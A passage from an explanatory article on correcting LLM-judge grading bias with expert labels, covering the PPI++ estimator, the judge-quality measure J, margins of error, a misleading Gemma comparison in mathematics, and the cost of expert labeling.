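Here e is the share of the labeled sample that experts passed, and p_sample and p_rest are the judge's pass rates on that sample and on the remaining answers. If the judge passes a larger share of the remaining answers than of the sample, the sample was probably harder than average, so the estimate goes up. The weight λ approaches zero as J does, so a poor judge has little influence. In the example with 200 labels, PPI++ would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points with the strict judge and 5.3 with the lenient one, slightly smaller than with the labels alone. PPI++ can still be wrong, as it was when it overstated Gemma's lead in biology.

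Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, with intervals, but a small difference does not guarantee that correction with shared error rates will be accurate. In mathematics, the two models were only 0.3 points apart and the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet this correction put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind.

A reliable comparison therefore needs expert labels for every system, so reuse saves much less. At six minutes per label, 200 labels for each of two systems would take a doctor 40 hours.
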